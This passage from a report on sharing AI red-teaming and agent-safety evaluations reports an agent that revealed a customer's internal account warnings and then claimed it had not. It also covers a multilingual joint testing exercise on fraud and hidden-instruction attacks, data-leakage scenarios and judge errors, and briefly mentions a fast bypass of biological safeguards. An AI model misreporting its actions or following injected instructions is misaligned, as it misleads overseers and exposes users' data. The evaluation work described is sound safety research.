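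From this advice, the phone company can tell that it is responsible for testing the link between its agent and its inbox. But the advice doesn't include success rates or costs, so the company can't use it to choose between a customised suite, human testers and an AI attacker. Shared comparisons could provide those figures. The companion report does mention one shared tool, Petri, which Anthropic used in a joint exercise with OpenAI and which the UK AI Security Institute used in its own testing.

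### A joint exercise in nine languages

Government institutes have tried sharing the testing itself. Representatives from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in the third joint exercise of their international network. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes didn't name the models they tested because the main aim was to learn how to test agents.

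Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and each institute that judged the results covered one to three languages. A single institute would have struggled to find native speakers of all nine languages.

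The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open model passed 14% to 35%. An agent also failed a harmless task if it refused it or couldn't use the tools, so these rates don't measure safety alone. In English, the agents didn't complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The Canadian team noticed that the smaller model did eight points better in Farsi than in English on sensitive information. They suspected that the model was too weak in Farsi to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. A reassuring score in a language that a model handles badly may therefore reflect its poor grasp of the language.

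The two language-model judges did poorly. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, for example when they passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. But in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so correcting the Mandarin results for leniency measured in another language would have made them less accurate.

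The UK led the other strand, on cyber skills. Testers ran two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 challenges) and Intercode (79), with ten attempts per challenge, and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and uncertainty about the success rate fell little after five attempts. Knowing this could have saved another institute testing similar models a good deal of money. But these findings have dated quickly, since newer models on AISI's simulated networks were still improving at 100 million tokens.

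The institutes also found faults in the tests. They searched the Intercode transcripts for keywords and found signs of a broken test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one challenge named a file that didn't exist, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every team using the same copy of the benchmark will have this problem, so a bug report from one team can help the others correct their scores.

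A shared finding is not always usable. Seah and colleagues report that one of two models did worse when testers made its choice of words more random, but their detailed results and their conclusions name different models. A reader choosing a setting for either model would have to rerun the test.

### Twelve routine tasks, tested twice

Singapore and Korea then tested how closely two institutes would agree if they used the same scenarios but built their own software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine office and personal tasks, six from each institute, none involving an attacker. In one, an agent writes welcome emails using files that also contain passwords and health information. In another, it has to send outsiders a meeting summary without revealing that the company may sue them.

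The scenarios cover five kinds of mistake:

- failing to recognise sensitive data
- sending information to the wrong people
- breaking a rule on handling data
- using or revealing more data than the task needs
- opening records that have nothing to do with the task

Three large models, two closed and one open, attempted each scenario ten times in each institute's set-up, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and judged the results. It answered between five and 15 yes-or-no questions per task about whether the agent had done the job correctly and whether it had handled the data safely.

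If an agent never sent an email, the judge marked questions about what the email revealed as not applicable, and those questions didn't count towards the safety score. Baek and colleagues also reported how often this happened, because an agent that gives up early can otherwise look safe. The rule was sometimes hard to apply. In one run, the agent read only the titles of some reports and never opened their sensitive contents. The judge described this as an effective protective measure, but a human annotator thought the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to protect the data.

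The table shows the percentage of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe. It leaves out 17 runs of Korea's scenarios that hit a limit in Singapore's set-up.

| Scenarios | Set-up | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | Singapore's | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's | Korea's | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea's | Singapore's | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea's | Korea's | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

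Five of the six pairs of results are within five points of each other, although Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce the scores. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it did the whole job correctly in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's set-up and 21 of 60 in Korea's. But B handled the data safely in all 60 runs in one set-up and 59 of 60 in the other, so a buyer who cared mainly about leaks would have chosen it based on either institute's results.

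Similar totals can also hide differences. Model C's results on Korea's scenarios were within a point of each other in the Korean and Singaporean set-ups, but safety questions didn't apply 19.1% of the time in Korea's and 2.5% in Singapore's. C apparently failed more often in Korea's set-up before it reached the risky step. The two set-ups shared scenarios and questions but differed in their tools, their limits and how the agent contacted the simulated user, so nobody can say which difference was responsible.

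The test also shows why evaluators should score safety separately from task success. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks for a supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's set-up, Models A and C did the job correctly in every run but also mishandled protected information in every run. In a refund scenario, an agent told a customer about the internal warnings on their account, then reported that it hadn't revealed them.

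The judge did much better than the judges in the joint exercise. In a sample of about 10% of Singapore's runs, it agreed with people on 99.3% of the questions, and on every question in 91.7% of the runs. The questions were factual, such as whether an email contained a password, which probably helped, but the models and languages also differed. In Korea's sample, the judge agreed with people on 95.6% of the questions. The other 18 answers came from about 36 runs, so up to half the runs could have contained a disputed answer.

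### Reasons to keep results private

Shared tests are easier to game, which is why Tegmark and colleagues want evaluators to keep their tests secure and up to date. Each new partner adds to the risk of a leak. If nine institutes hold the same private items and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 17%. Even if the items stay secret, developers who know which attack tool evaluators prefer can train their models against it.

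Comparisons can also help attackers decide what to try first, even if they include no prompts. AISI's expert needed only ten minutes to break one system's biological safeguards because a publicly known weakness could still be exploited. An attacker who learns that scripts fail against a certain product but people succeed in long conversations can start with the conversations.

Another objection is that vendors will publish only flattering results. If a vendor compares its tool with an equally good rival 20 times, its tool will win about ten times by luck. If the vendor publishes just those ten, readers will see only wins, even though every published figure is accurate. It is hard to know how often this happens, because outsiders can't see the unpublished comparisons. But companies that sell red-teaming tools or services have produced many of the published comparisons, including Dreadnode's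 study of Crucible and Lasso's test of harnesses.

### Sharing less, later or with fewer people

An evaluator can publish results and keep the test items private. This makes the test harder to game, but outsiders have to trust that the items are fair. Gray Swan keeps the items in its tracker private but names the models, which helps buyers choose one. The Singapore and Korean institutes withheld the models' names and described their scenarios, which helps other evaluators build tests.

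Publishing part of a benchmark may work better than publishing all or none of it. An evaluator could write 1,000 items, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If a new model fails 2% of the published items and 9% of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published half, intentionally or not.

Delaying publication of a comparison gives the developer time to fix a fault it reveals. The delay works well for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. It also leaves other evaluators relying on a test already known to miss some failures. Whoever ran the comparison could warn them early that, for example, a benchmark misses failures in long conversations, and keep the transcripts private until the developer has fixed the fault.

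Restricted access lets a small group exchange transcripts and check one another's judges, but it tends to leave out evaluators with few resources, who have the most to gain. Tegmark and colleagues also suggest that evaluators and developers hide information from each other, so that the evaluator can't take the model and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. This doesn't stop the evaluator from leaking the tests.

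None of these measures deals with selective publication, and secrecy makes it worse. The remedy is to announce every comparison before running it and publish the outcome whichever method does better. Evaluators can do this without revealing how any attack worked, so publishing results conflicts less with keeping attacks secret than it seems to. How much else they publish should depend on the harm. An evaluator who finds that local testers catch insults that a benchmark misses can probably publish nearly everything. One who finds a better way to get biological weapons advice out of a model should tell the developer and very few others.

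### A record that others can use

The 2026 edition of the Consensus lists what an evaluation report should document: the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure (how the tester tried to bring out the behaviour), the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. This is a good start for a single test, but someone choosing between tools also needs to know the attempt budget, the judge's errors, the cost and the failures that each tool missed.

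In the invented example below, the phone company has hidden 40 fake account numbers, each behind a different obstacle, and asked both human testers and its AI attacker to find them.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System version | A frozen copy of the customer-service agent, with its model, instructions and filters unchanged throughout |
| Environment | Chat and email, with fake accounts and no real customers |
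| Task | Obtain each of the 40 account numbers without passing the identity check |
| Elicitation | Six experienced testers, and one AI attacker with a named model and harness; both could read the help pages |
| Success criteria | The number reaches the tester in any form |
| Assumptions | An agent that leaks a fake number would also leak a real one to an outsider |
| Attempt budget | Up to 200 messages per number; the testers also had a limit of 96 hours in total |
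| Result | Testers obtained 14 numbers, the attacker 22 |
| Judge error | A program missed two of the 36 leaks, which a person found by reading the other transcripts |
| Cost, including review | Testers $6,240, or $446 per leak; attacker $1,900, or $86 per leak |
| Failures missed | The attacker missed five that the testers found, all in long conversations about family matters; the testers missed 13 that the attacker found, ten of them through email |

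The company could publish all of this while keeping the obstacles and transcripts private. The last entry covers only failures that one side found and the other missed. Neither side obtained the remaining 13 numbers. They may be safe, or a better attacker might obtain them.

Suppose a bank plans to test a similar agent that doesn't read email. If the bank saw only the totals, it would expect the AI attacker to find far more leaks than human testers. But without the ten email leaks, the attacker found 12 and the testers found 14, which is too close to show that either is better. The bank might still start with the attacker, which cost less than a third as much, and then pay people to try the long family conversations that the attacker handled badly.
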